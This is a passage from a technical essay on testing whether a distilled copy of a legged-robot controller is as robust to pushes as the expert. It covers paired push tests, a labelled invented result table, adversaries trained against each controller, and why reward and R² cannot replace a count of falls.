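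*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) instead tries to find different kinds of failure with few tests, using earlier results to choose the next scenarios. With 30 tests of a quadruped, it found more varied failures than random sampling did. However, the comparison used only two random seeds, and failure meant following the commanded velocity badly, which includes stopping early as well as falling. The approach could suit expensive hardware tests, but it cannot give the failure rate under ordinary pushes because it deliberately selects hard cases.

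### A paired test of expert and copy

A paired test applies the same disturbances to the expert and the copy and compares the results case by case. Kim and colleagues tested two humanoid controllers this way, with the same pushes and simulated sensor noise. They wrote down their criteria in advance. The new controller recovered in 65 of 80 runs and the old one in 62, but in the 24 runs with several pushes in a row, the new one recovered in 15 and the old one in 17. That two-run difference could easily be chance, but it shows why a better total does not rule out a loss in one kind of case.

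For a walking robot and its copy, the test could work as follows:

1. Save simulator states from many points in the expert's stride, and as many from the copy's. Include the previous action and any gait clock, since the copy may use them as inputs.
2. Start both controllers from each saved state, with the same push, ground, payload and sensor noise. They then begin at the same measured speed, so neither benefits from walking more slowly.
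3. Choose pushes from inside the copy's data, from the expert's training range and from beyond both, including some that make the expert fall.
4. Record whether the robot falls and whether it regains its gait within a fixed time.
5. Run the expert again with different sensor noise.

Simulation makes this affordable, since the 1,600 push cases estimated for training would need only 3,200 runs for the two controllers.

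Here is an invented result for 1,000 pushes:

| | Copy stays up | Copy falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert stays up** | 890 | 60 |
| **Expert falls** | 40 | 10 |

The copy falls in 60 of the 950 cases (6.3%) in which the expert recovers. Their overall survival rates are closer, at 95% for the expert and 93% for the copy, because the copy also stays up in 40 cases in which the expert falls. In practice, those 40 cases may not make up for the 60 falls. If most of the 60 are pushes from the left, the copy would be a poor choice for a robot that people often pass on that side.

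We compare the table's counts of 60 and 40 to test whether the copy falls more often overall. If the controllers were equally robust, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time, so the evidence is borderline. We examine the 60 cases in which only the copy fell to see whether it has lost particular recoveries.

Some of those 60 losses may be due to chance, because near the limit a tiny difference can decide whether a robot falls, as may have happened with Digit. Running the expert a second time helps estimate how many. If it falls in 25 of the cases it survived the first time, chance could explain about 25 of the copy's 60 losses, leaving about 35 to explain. Engineers can then rerun those cases several times, look for a shared direction or stride phase, and inspect the copy's rules for that direction or phase.

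### Retraining the adversary against the copy

Random pushes could miss a weakness in the copy, as they did in Shi and colleagues' simple controller, so the comparison should also include an adversary trained against the copy. An adversary trained against the expert learns to exploit the expert's weaknesses, and a copy that withstands it may just have different ones.

Shi and colleagues first let an adversary push the robot sideways in only one direction, and retrained the controller until it was more robust to those attacks. A new adversary, free to push both ways, then toppled the robot mainly with pushes from the other side. Copying also changes a controller, and nobody knows in advance where the new weaknesses will be.

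Each controller should therefore face an adversary trained against it, with the same limits and amount of training. Shi and colleagues' adversary learns from how the robot responds and doesn't need access to the controller's internals, so it could attack a tree or a formula as easily as a network. Researchers could then lower the force limit until each robot stays up, and compare the two limits. If the expert falls only when its adversary can use at least 80 newtons, but the copy falls at 50, copying has probably reduced robustness.

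Running the expert's adversary on the copy is still useful because it shows whether the copy inherited a known weakness. But if the adversary fails to topple the copy, that is only weak evidence of robustness, because each training run tends to settle on one kind of attack, and Shi and colleagues offer no guarantee of finding every weakness. Failures across several training runs with different starting points would be stronger evidence, although only a formal proof could rule out a fall.

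### Why reward and R² cannot replace a count of falls

Shi and colleagues also trained an adversary to minimise the controller's reward, and it never learned to make the robot fall. A fall ended the run with a reward of zero, while bad walking kept adding penalties, so the adversary could lower the reward further by keeping the robot on its feet and making it walk badly. A low reward therefore doesn't mean that the robot fell.

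Average reward can also rise as falls become more common. Suppose that in the invented table a fall halves a run's reward, and the copy gets 3% more reward than the expert while walking, as Acero and Li's copies did when trotting. The copy's average reward is about 2% higher than the expert's, although the copy falls 70 times and the expert 50.

R² is no better at detecting the loss, because rare states barely affect it. If each of the 60 lost recoveries comes from ten bad actions, those actions make up only 0.24% of the steps in 1,000 five-second runs. R² can still be about 0.998 even if the mean squared error on those steps equals the variance of the expert's actions.
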